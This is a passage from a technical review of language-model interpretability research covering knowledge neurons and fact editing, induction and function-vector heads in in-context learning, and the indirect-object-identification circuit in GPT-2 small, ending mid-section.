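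The edits worked so well that there was little variation to explain, with average scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never explained more than an additional 3.2%. It added only about 3% even in the task they designed to resemble tracing most closely, which was forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt.

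Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer may override what other layers add to the residual stream. On this view, tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a researcher can change the answer. They stress that their result does not mean the tracing findings are false.

That defence weakens the storage claim, because Dai and Meng had both used successful interventions as evidence of where facts are stored. If an edit works almost as well in the wrong layer as in the right one, its success is not evidence of location. The common reply that editing works in practice is correct, but it supports a claim about controlling a model's output, not about where facts are stored. The reply is also truer of ROME than of knowledge neurons. When Yao and colleagues tested editing through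 knowledge neurons on two sets of facts in 2023, it changed the answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

### Two neurons for grammatical number

Niu and colleagues tested whether the method of Dai and colleagues picks out knowledge at all by applying it to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the method found one neuron for singular words (number 2096 in layer 10) and one for plural words (number 1094 in layer 9). The plural neuron passed the method's thresholds for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun and for none with "this" or "that". By several measures, grammatical number was as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and in the same upper layers.

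Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of words the search had not used, such as "two", "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which appears more often with plurals but can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. The neuron's influence was also limited, since BERT preferred the correct word in all the sentence pairs before the intervention and in 94.8% of them afterwards.

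Finding neurons for grammar shows that the method picks out neurons that affect an answer whatever the answer is about, so passing its thresholds is not a reason to call a neuron a "knowledge neuron". There could still be neurons for facts, since a model needs to represent both facts and grammar.

Their other tests concerned ROME. Researchers usually check that an edit carries over to a rephrased prompt, but Yao and colleagues had already shown that this test is lenient. Edits carried over to simple rephrasings about 90% of the time, but to the consequences of the changed fact only about 50% of the time. For example, after an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also give Boston instead of Dublin as the city where he studied.

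Niu and colleagues added two requirements, symmetry and synonymy. Symmetry requires that a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", but in one example the edited GPT-2 XL still answered "Italy". Synonymy requires that a change to who treats a toothache also apply to tooth pain. When they changed "dentist" to "lawyer", the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. On sets of 234 and 703 capitals and 568 people's professions, ROME changed the edited sentence at least 96% of the time in both models they tested, but did much worse on symmetry and synonymy.

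The symmetry test is demanding because the edit gives Canada a new capital without removing Italy's, so the reversed sentence has two competing answers. A model may also learn "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as separate associations, so even a perfectly precise edit to one would not change the other. The failures on synonyms are harder to explain away. Together the results suggest that ROME changes a link from a particular subject to an answer. Whether such a link counts as stored knowledge depends partly on the definition, and Niu and colleagues prefer to call what these layers hold "token expression patterns".

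They also repeated causal tracing and found the roles of feed-forward layers and attention less stable than Meng and colleagues had thought. On average over many facts, feed-forward layers had their main effect early and attention had its effect late, but the feed-forward layers also had a weaker late effect. For subject-verb agreement, the feed-forward layers had their strongest effect at layers 30–35, later than attention, which peaked at about layer 25.

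Hase and colleagues inferred that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not always help change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree. They think editing falls short because it relies on an incomplete understanding that leaves out attention, and that an account of the whole circuit would lead to better control.

### From facts to phrasings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, cite both challenges and try to repair the thesis instead of dropping it. If a few neurons store a fact, then different phrasings of a question about it should lead to the same neurons. For each fact, they found the neurons for each phrasing separately and calculated

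consistency = (neurons found for more than one phrasing) / (neurons found for any phrasing)

Suppose three phrasings lead to the sets {a, b, c}, {b, d, e} and {f, g}. Of the seven distinct neurons, only b appears in more than one set, so the consistency is 1/7, or about 0.14. Dai's thresholds would hide this kind of disagreement because they keep only neurons that recur across phrasings.

The researchers called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. They then erased facts by setting the neurons' weights to zero and checked whether the erasure carried over to other phrasings.

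| | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7b | LLaMA3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that three search methods all class as inconsistent | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Carry-over after erasing one phrasing's neurons, consistent facts | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| The same, inconsistent facts | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Carry-over after erasing all phrasings' neurons, inconsistent facts | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Rise in perplexity from erasing all of them | 202% | 150% | 105% |

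Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so the last row means that removing every neuron connected with an inconsistent fact seriously damaged the model. Removing only the neurons for a single phrasing raised perplexity by at most 6%, but the model could still produce the fact when prompted with other phrasings.

Chen and colleagues therefore proposed "query localization", in which a set of neurons is tied to a particular way of asking about a fact, and attention selects the set that fits the prompt. When they suppressed the attention scores that mattered most for a query, the activations of its knowledge neurons fell, while those of other neurons changed little. They also used the idea to choose neurons with high and steady scores across phrasings. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the average erasure score was 0.51 with these neurons, compared with 0.43 with the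 neurons for one phrasing and 0.42 with the neurons for all phrasings. Erasing the chosen neurons increased perplexity by 9%.

An unreliable search would also produce different neurons for different phrasings. The agreement between three search methods makes this less likely, but all three are versions of the same gradient technique and could share its errors. The erasure results are better evidence because they don't depend on comparing lists of neurons. Either explanation weakens the original claim. Even among the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3-8b, the average consistency with Dai's method was only 0.16.

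The revised label keeps the words "knowledge neuron" but changes their meaning considerably. If most facts have different neurons for different phrasings, finding the neurons for one phrasing does not locate the fact.

### Routing neurons and entity cells

Two papers from April 2026 support different conclusions. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) argues that knowledge neurons route information already in the residual stream rather than store facts. He applied Dai's attribution method to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. If the neurons stored particular facts, different neurons should score highly for prompts about Paris, Jupiter and gold. Instead, eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts.

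Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. According to Balogh, these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "a", and removing them lets through an answer that attention has already supplied. Copying the neurons' activations between prompts about different countries did not transfer the capital in any of the five pairs tested.

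The rise in probability is puzzling, because zeroing a single neuron with a high positive attribution score should lower the answer's probability. Zeroing 20 neurons together may have a different effect from zeroing them one by one. If the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, it would also have included neurons that lower the answer's probability. Either way, the top 20 neurons for one prompt are not the same set as the two to five that recur across phrasings of one fact.

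The evidence is also narrow because it comes from 20 prompts and a single layer of one model with 124 million parameters. Meng and colleagues located factual recall in the middle of the network, so that layer is an unlikely place to find it. Balogh accepts that middle layers may promote correct answers and leaves open whether Dai's neurons in BERT store facts. His suggestion that ROME changes routing instead of stored facts goes further than his data, since ROME normally edits much earlier layers.

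The other paper favours localisation, but of a different thing. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or organisation whatever the prompt asks about it. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured how far each neuron's activation was from its average on unrelated text, in standard deviations (*z*). They then ranked the neurons by

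*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z* + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high for a neuron that responds strongly and by a similar amount each time. A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 scores 12.

Across 200 well-known entities in the model Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing the top neuron had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities.

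The researchers then replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average activity of all the entities, and switched on one entity's neurons. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name. With the right neurons active, the correct answer was among the model's top five next tokens for 63.3% of the questions. With another entity's neurons, or none, the figure was 1.8%. Switching on one neuron worked almost as often as switching on several, for 41 of 79 entities compared with 42.

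These are large effects with good controls, although the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the results look better. Multiplying by −3 also reverses and triples a neuron's contribution instead of just removing it. The test therefore shows that the neuron can block recall, but is weaker evidence that recall normally needs it. The effects were also much less consistent in most of the other six models.

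It is less clear whether the neurons represent entities or only names. The evidence for entities is that misspellings of "Barack Obama" usually shared the same top-ranked neuron, as did the names for Paris in different languages. But the published list assigns both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid to one neuron, number 10473 in layer 2, and both Japan and the Empire of Japan to another. Since the search reads activations at the last token of the name, these neurons may partly be responding to the words "Madrid" and "Japan".

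Yona and colleagues describe the Obama cell as an access point to facts, such as the name of his wife, that the model stores elsewhere in a distributed form. This account can fit with the challenges to knowledge neurons, because a single neuron may identify whom a question is about even if no small group of neurons stores the answer.

### Using the label in 2026

Neither Balogh nor Yona and colleagues cite Hase or Niu, although both papers discuss the work of Dai and Meng. The earlier challenges would have supported Balogh's argument with evidence from larger models. Hase's result is a reason for caution about the entity cells, since an intervention that works at one location does not show that it would fail at others.

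The storage claim also persists in theoretical work. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in the abstract of *MLPs are Hebbians* that recent work "has shown" that factual knowledge resides in feed-forward layers. In their introduction, they cite Geva and Dai and write only that prior work "suggests" it. They cite neither Hase nor Niu. Omitting Hase matters little, because the layers he and his colleagues traced and edited were all feed-forward layers, but Niu's argument that attention is part of the explanation bears directly on the claim.

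However, Garcia and colleagues reject the idea that each fact has its own neurons, because a layer built that way would need too many parameters for the facts it holds. They also give storage an exact meaning. A layer *g* stores a set of facts if, for the key *k*<sub>i</sub> of every fact, the output is closer to the right value than to any other:

*g*(*k*<sub>i</sub>) · *v*<sub>right</sub> > *g*(*k*<sub>i</sub>) · *v*<sub>other</sub>

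They prove that, for keys and values spread evenly in all directions, a feed-forward layer can store *F* facts with a number of parameters proportional to *F* log *F*, which is the best possible rate. In a one-layer transformer trained on invented facts about books and their authors, they replaced the feed-forward layer with one that held a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 for making the intended changes and no others, against 0.550 for the best existing editing method. So a feed-forward layer can store facts in a small network built for the purpose. They leave to future research whether large trained models work this way.

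The label has spread beyond facts. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, use Dai's attribution method to find "know-bias neurons", which they describe as encoding a model's knowledge of social bias. They ask 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, and select the neurons that contribute most to the expected answers. In each of three models, strengthening these neurons while the model runs had the best average rank among eight methods on tests of bias. It did much better than strengthening the same number of random neurons.

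That is good evidence of control, which may be enough for a user who only wants lower bias scores. The evidence that the neurons hold knowledge of bias is weaker. In one of the paper's examples, about Eritrean men, strengthening the neurons made a continuation about looking for a car to steal more likely (from 0.11 to 0.50) and one about taking food to a homeless shelter less likely (from 0.84 to 0.50). The benchmark counts this as an improvement because it treats an even split as unbiased, but one would not expect this result from neurons that help a model recognise a stereotype.

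## Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task or a prediction from material in the prompt, without retraining. For example, if a story introduces a character called Zorvan Pell, the model will readily continue a later "Zorvan" with "Pell", although the name never appeared in its training data. The best-known explanation of in-context learning is the induction head, a type of attention head that Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers in 2021.

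Induction heads almost certainly copy repeated text, but researchers disagree about whether they are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Much of the disagreement arises because "induction head" and "in-context learning" each have two meanings.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

An attention head computes its weights by comparing vectors. It multiplies the residual stream at the current token *i* by one matrix to get a query *q*<sub>i</sub>, and the stream at each available token *j* by another matrix to get a key *k*<sub>j</sub>. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on token *j* is

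*A*<sub>ij</sub> = exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>m</sub>)

Most of the attention therefore goes to tokens whose keys match the query. Elhage and colleagues studied a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Suppose such a model reads "Zorvan Pell met Zorvan", and each word is one token:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token to the token after it. The stream at "Pell" now contains the information that "Zorvan" came just before.
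2. In the second layer, the induction head makes its query from the current token, the second "Zorvan". It makes its keys from the information that the previous-token head has copied, so the query matches the key at "Pell". If *q* · *k* is 4 at "Pell" and 0 at the other three tokens, "Pell" receives *e*<sup>4</sup> / (*e*<sup>4</sup> + 3), or 95% of the attention.
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the probability that the next token is "Pell".

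The same steps predict [B] after a sequence of the form [A][B] … [A], whatever tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this with random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. A one-layer model cannot carry out these steps because the induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

This account is simplified even for the two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a software bug that had hidden some of the connections between heads, and found that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous token.

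A different pair of heads can produce the same behaviour. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both versions. In the alternative, a "duplicate-token head" finds the earlier "Zorvan" and copies its position, number 1, to the current token. The induction head then attends to position 2. The duplicate-token head changes the induction head's query, whereas the previous-token head changes its keys.

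### A definition by behaviour

Tracing these connections is much harder in a large model with feed-forward layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must have two properties:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
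- Copying: the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to.

Researchers usually measure prefix matching with an induction score. In the version that Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used, the model reads 50 random tokens *r*<sub>1</sub> … *r*<sub>50</sub> followed by the same 50 again, written *r*′<sub>1</sub> … *r*′<sub>50</sub>. The score adds up the attention that goes from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence:

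*S* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *A*(*r*′<sub>i</sub> → *r*<sub>i+1</sub>)

The researchers divide by the total attention to get a number between 0 and 1, then average it over 1,000 random sequences. A head that sends 80% of its attention to the right place scores 0.8.

The prefix-matching score covers only half of the definition of an induction head, since it does not measure copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. On ordinary text, this head helped to translate between English, French and German.

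### Six arguments for a larger role

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They had in mind a looser kind of matching as well as literal copying, in which the earlier text only resembles the current text. They also chose one of two meanings of in-context learning. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model completes another. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its start:

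token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A difference of 0.4 means this probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token (*e*<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 1.5).

They gave six arguments, based on 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of heads. They also rated how well each argument supported the claim that induction heads perform the majority of in-context learning:

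| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium | Weak |
| Ablating induction heads removes in-context learning | Strong | No data |
| Heads that copy random tokens also do more abstract matching | – | Plausibility only |
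| The known mechanism should help to predict later tokens | Weak | – |
| Measurements look alike in small and large models | – | Analogy only |

In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short stage early in training, the same stage in which induction heads formed. The models' predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as one would expect if the models had started copying. They became better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". But a common cause could explain the timing. Models may learn at this stage to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

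To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed how heads compute their keys:

new *k*<sub>j</sub> = *s* *k*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − *s*) *k*<sub>j−1</sub>

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. Mixing in the previous token's key replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is sufficient for the early jump, but larger models may add other mechanisms later in training.

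The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, they showed that almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and relied partly on examples instead. One head was tested on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention from each colon went to earlier lines of the same type. The head also passed the test on random tokens.

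Olsson and colleagues acknowledged these limits, calling the case for large models "circumstantial" and writing that induction heads "might" be responsible for most in-context learning in them. The alternative they found most compelling was that large models have room for other combinations of heads, which could together contribute more than induction heads.

### One name for two things

Since 2022, "induction head" has meant both a circuit whose workings researchers understand in a two-layer model and any head that passes a behavioural test. One interpretability researcher who pointed this out had met many people who wrongly believed that the mechanism was known in large models too. The mistake is easy to make in an argument like this:

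- An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token by means of a previous-token head, and copies what came next.
- Induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models.
- Therefore most in-context learning in large models consists of finding earlier copies of tokens and copying what came next.

The first statement describes the circuit in the two-layer model. The second statement originally included "might", but even without that word it is about heads that pass the test on random tokens. The conclusion would follow only if those heads used the same circuit and did nothing else on ordinary text.

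The translation head is a counterexample to the second condition. Random tokens have no grammar, topic or meaning, so copying is almost the only strategy that helps to predict them. A head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may just copy when given random tokens. The test has the same weakness as naming an image unit from its strongest images, since both rely on a narrow and unusual set of inputs. In GPT-2, some heads that researchers named for moving people's names also score highly on the test.

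### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with another candidate mechanism for in-context learning, the function-vector head. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. had separately found that some heads carry a compact representation of the task in a few-shot prompt. Adding this "function vector" to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without examples.

Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word, and the prompt contains pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small" before ending with "fast:". To score a head, the researchers average its output over many prompts of this kind. They then shuffle the answers within a prompt, so that "hot" might go with "small", and replace the head's output with the saved average:

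function-vector score = *P*(right answer with the average inserted) − *P*(right answer on the shuffled prompt)

If the probability of "slow" rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. This is a form of activation patching, so the score measures the head's effect on the model's answer, unlike the induction score, which measures only where the head attends.

Yin and Steinhardt computed induction and function-vector scores for the heads of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and shared 5–15% of their heads in the other five. But the scores were related, since in most models a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

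This makes a simple ablation misleading. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so removing the 10% with the highest induction scores takes out 102. Those probably include many of the model's 20 or so function-vector heads, and any damage could come from losing them. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also ran ablations "with exclusion", in which they removed one type of head but kept every head that scored in the top 2% for the other type.

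They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and removed each head by replacing its output with its average. Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found, but less than removing function-vector heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

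The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage without removing it. But the advantage cannot explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing heads at random. This result contradicts the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in these larger models.

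Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, before there were function-vector heads. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

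Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, though some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, heads that seem to change from induction heads into function-vector heads may still perform induction along with something else, which would make their attention more varied and lower their induction scores. This second explanation fits poorly with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms in-context learning. Ablating heads in a trained model cannot show whether the model needed induction heads to develop function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training.

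### Why the two measures disagree

When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations using the token-loss difference, the ranking of the two kinds of head reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads.

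Part of the reason is that the measures test different abilities. By the 500th token, an ordinary text has usually repeated many names and phrases, and a head that copies earlier text can predict the repeats. In the prompt about opposites, the answer "slow" probably appears nowhere, so the model can't copy it and has to infer the task and apply it to a new word.

Results from Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, show that the subtraction in the token-loss difference also matters. They removed 9% of the heads from models with about 3 billion parameters and recorded the increase in loss at each position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads increased the loss by a roughly constant amount. Removing induction heads increased it only a little early in the text and more later.

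The token-loss difference measures how much a component's contribution grows with position, not its total contribution, because an equal increase in loss at both positions cancels out. If removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 at both the 50th and the 500th token, for example, the difference stays the same. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 at the 50th token and 0.20 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.15, even though the model predicts the 500th token better without its induction heads than without its function-vector heads. In the conventionally trained model that Kapl and colleagues tested, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads for predicting later tokens.

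These results narrow the 2022 claim but do not refute it. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning and explained which one they were measuring. In that sense, their result for small attention-only models stands, and induction heads contribute in larger models too. Nobody has shown that they contribute the majority there, only that they matter more than function-vector heads on this measure. The inference from the token-loss difference to few-shot learning fails. Other researchers often made that inference, and Olsson and colleagues encouraged it somewhat by arguing that their measure correlates with few-shot tasks on average.

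### When models rely on induction heads

The importance of induction heads also depends on how a model acquires its layers. Kapl and colleagues compared a conventional 36-layer model with two alternatives. The "grown" model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of layers during training, and the copies then learned independently. The "looped" model passed its activations through the same eight-layer block twice.

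The conventional, grown and looped models all reproduced the pattern that Yin and Steinhardt had found. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the conventional one. So induction heads can contribute to few-shot learning in a model of this size, even after researchers exclude the leading function-vector heads. Ten of the 12 strongest induction heads in the finished grown model were copies or descendants of two heads in its original four layers.

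A high induction score is a poor guide to this contribution. After training, the looped model's strongest heads had scores close to those in the conventional model, yet the looped model relied more on its induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch when they tried to encourage induction directly by training models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short, repeated random sequences. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than in models trained on text alone, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on text alone did best on a set of 19 simple tasks.

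Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads from each layer. Scores on those tasks fell by 15–23% in the models trained on text alone and by 5–19% in the models also trained to copy, some of them in reverse order. At each size, every model trained to copy lost less than the model trained on text alone. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copying training produced several heads that could replace one another, much like the backup heads that complicate other ablations. The results for the smallest models call for caution, since removing random heads from one of them raised its score by 17%. Sabry and Belz also did not exclude function-vector heads, so some of the damage they attribute to induction heads may come from removing heads that are both.

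### Copying tokens and copying words

Other work splits the label "induction head" by what the head copies. Models often divide a word into several tokens, such as "w", "ax" and "wing" for "waxwing". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "token induction heads", which copy one token at a time, from "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a whole word.

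"The Dual-Route Model of Induction" identifies two kinds of induction heads by patching the output of one head at a time from one prompt into another. For concept induction heads, the first prompt repeats a sequence ending in "waxwing", and the second lacks the earlier copy. The patch is applied at the token just before the repeated word. If it raises the probability of "ax", the word's second token, the head is probably carrying the whole word. The test for token induction heads uses random tokens and measures the effect on the next one. In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, few heads ranked near the top on both tests.

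Removing concept induction heads from Llama-2-7b damaged its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Removing token induction heads had the opposite effect. The model could copy ordinary English words with either group intact. With 32 token induction heads removed, it tended to paraphrase sentences it would normally have repeated exactly. When Feucht and colleagues did the same to Llama-3-8b, it wrote an equivalent one-line expression instead of copying a Python loop exactly. The separation between the two groups was less clear in Pythia.

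Concept induction heads are related to function-vector heads, and in both Llama models one head ranked first on both scores. But the two groups had different effects on translation. Patching the concept induction heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one made the model output the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads between prompts changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Concept induction heads therefore seem to carry the meaning to be expressed, and function-vector heads the task to perform on it.

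These findings support part of the broader 2022 idea that heads match and copy meanings as well as tokens. They also show that testing on random tokens is a poor way to find such heads, because random tokens contain no words to copy. Some of the remaining disagreement is about names. Feucht and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues call function-vector heads "symbolic induction heads" because they see them as performing induction over abstract variables. If function-vector heads counted as induction heads, induction heads would drive few-shot learning, but the claim would no longer be about heads that copy repeated tokens. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) splits the newer label as well, separating function-vector heads into "writers" and "cancellers".

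### The label in 2026

Several recent works still combine the 2021 circuit with the 2022 claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the discovery of induction heads a landmark, credits it to Olsson and colleagues, and defines induction heads as a circuit of at least two heads. Sabry and Belz also credit the 2022 paper with introducing the two-head circuit, although that paper defined induction heads by behaviour to avoid tracing the circuit in large models. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, lists induction heads among the established theoretical frameworks that explain model behaviour, which is fair for copying but too strong for in-context learning in general.

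*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) first describes in-context learning as adapting to new tasks from examples, then calls the induction head the "canonical circuit" for it in language models. The evidence for that role is weakest for this few-shot meaning of the term. The paper goes on to show that the circuit can match contexts approximately and so reproduce some of the smoothing methods of older statistical language models. This narrower result does not depend on the introduction.

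Barez and colleagues are more careful to limit the causal evidence from ablation to the attention-only model, and they say that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger ones. They add that the "core principle" of retrieving tokens by matching repeated sequences "remains the same". This is a reasonable description of how large models continue repeated text, but it would be a poor description of how they learn a task from examples.

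In other papers, how much the label can support depends on the test. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head from small models impairs in-context learning, but it measures in-context learning by how well the model completes a copied sequence. Removing a head chosen for its behaviour on repeated tokens would be expected to affect copying. The paper does limit its conclusion in another way, because removing the feed-forward layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses the name more modestly, for three heads with high induction scores.

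Kapl and colleagues adopt the distinction most fully. They treat few-shot performance and the token-loss difference as related but separate measurements, citing Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt for this, and report both measurements throughout. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) credits Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper only with the copying mechanism of in-context learning. It describes the heads that read the answer from few-shot examples as induction heads that match an item's class instead of an identical token. If this holds widely, the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed does contribute to few-shot learning, but a test on random tokens could miss the heads responsible.

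## Name-mover heads and the circuit for completing names

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a public model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes such sentences. They described a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and sorted its 26 heads into seven labelled classes. Later research replaced one of these labels with a more accurate one.

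Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by the logit difference:

logit difference = ln [*P*(right name) / *P*(wrong name)]

The average was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

### How the circuit works

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which is activation patching along chosen routes only, such as the direct route from a head to the output. The replacement activity came from sentences with three unrelated names, which contain no repeated name and so no clue to the answer. On the example sentence, the circuit has three steps:

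1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and copy its position. Induction heads, working with previous-token heads, supply the same information by another route.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) collect this information from the second "John" and add it to the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend less to "John".
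3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two "negative name movers" oppose the third step by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Eight "backup name movers" copy names mainly when the regular name movers are missing.

| Label | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Name mover (3 heads) | Average attention of 59% to the right name. When attending to a name, they put it among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head |
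| Negative name mover (2) | The same copying test with the sign reversed gives 98%, against 12% for an average head |
| S-inhibition (4) | Patching all four shifts the name movers' attention towards the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | On random tokens, they attend to the earlier copy of a repeated token |
| Induction and previous-token | The usual tests on repeated random tokens |
| Backup name mover (8) | The largest direct effects on the output after the name movers are gone |

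The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. To find where the position information comes from, Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in activity from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using activity from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. This is good evidence that the duplicate-token and induction heads carry a position rather than a particular name.

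Other parts of the account are less secure. The induction heads point to a position here, which is not the role they were named for, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how they do this. They also left the feed-forward layers in place throughout, although the model cannot do the task with only the first of these layers.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing the activity of every head outside it with that head's average activity on the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They called this test faithfulness.

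A circuit can be faithful and still leave out components that the model uses. If a model has two identical routes to the answer, either route passes on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M*, and compared the logit differences *F* that remained:

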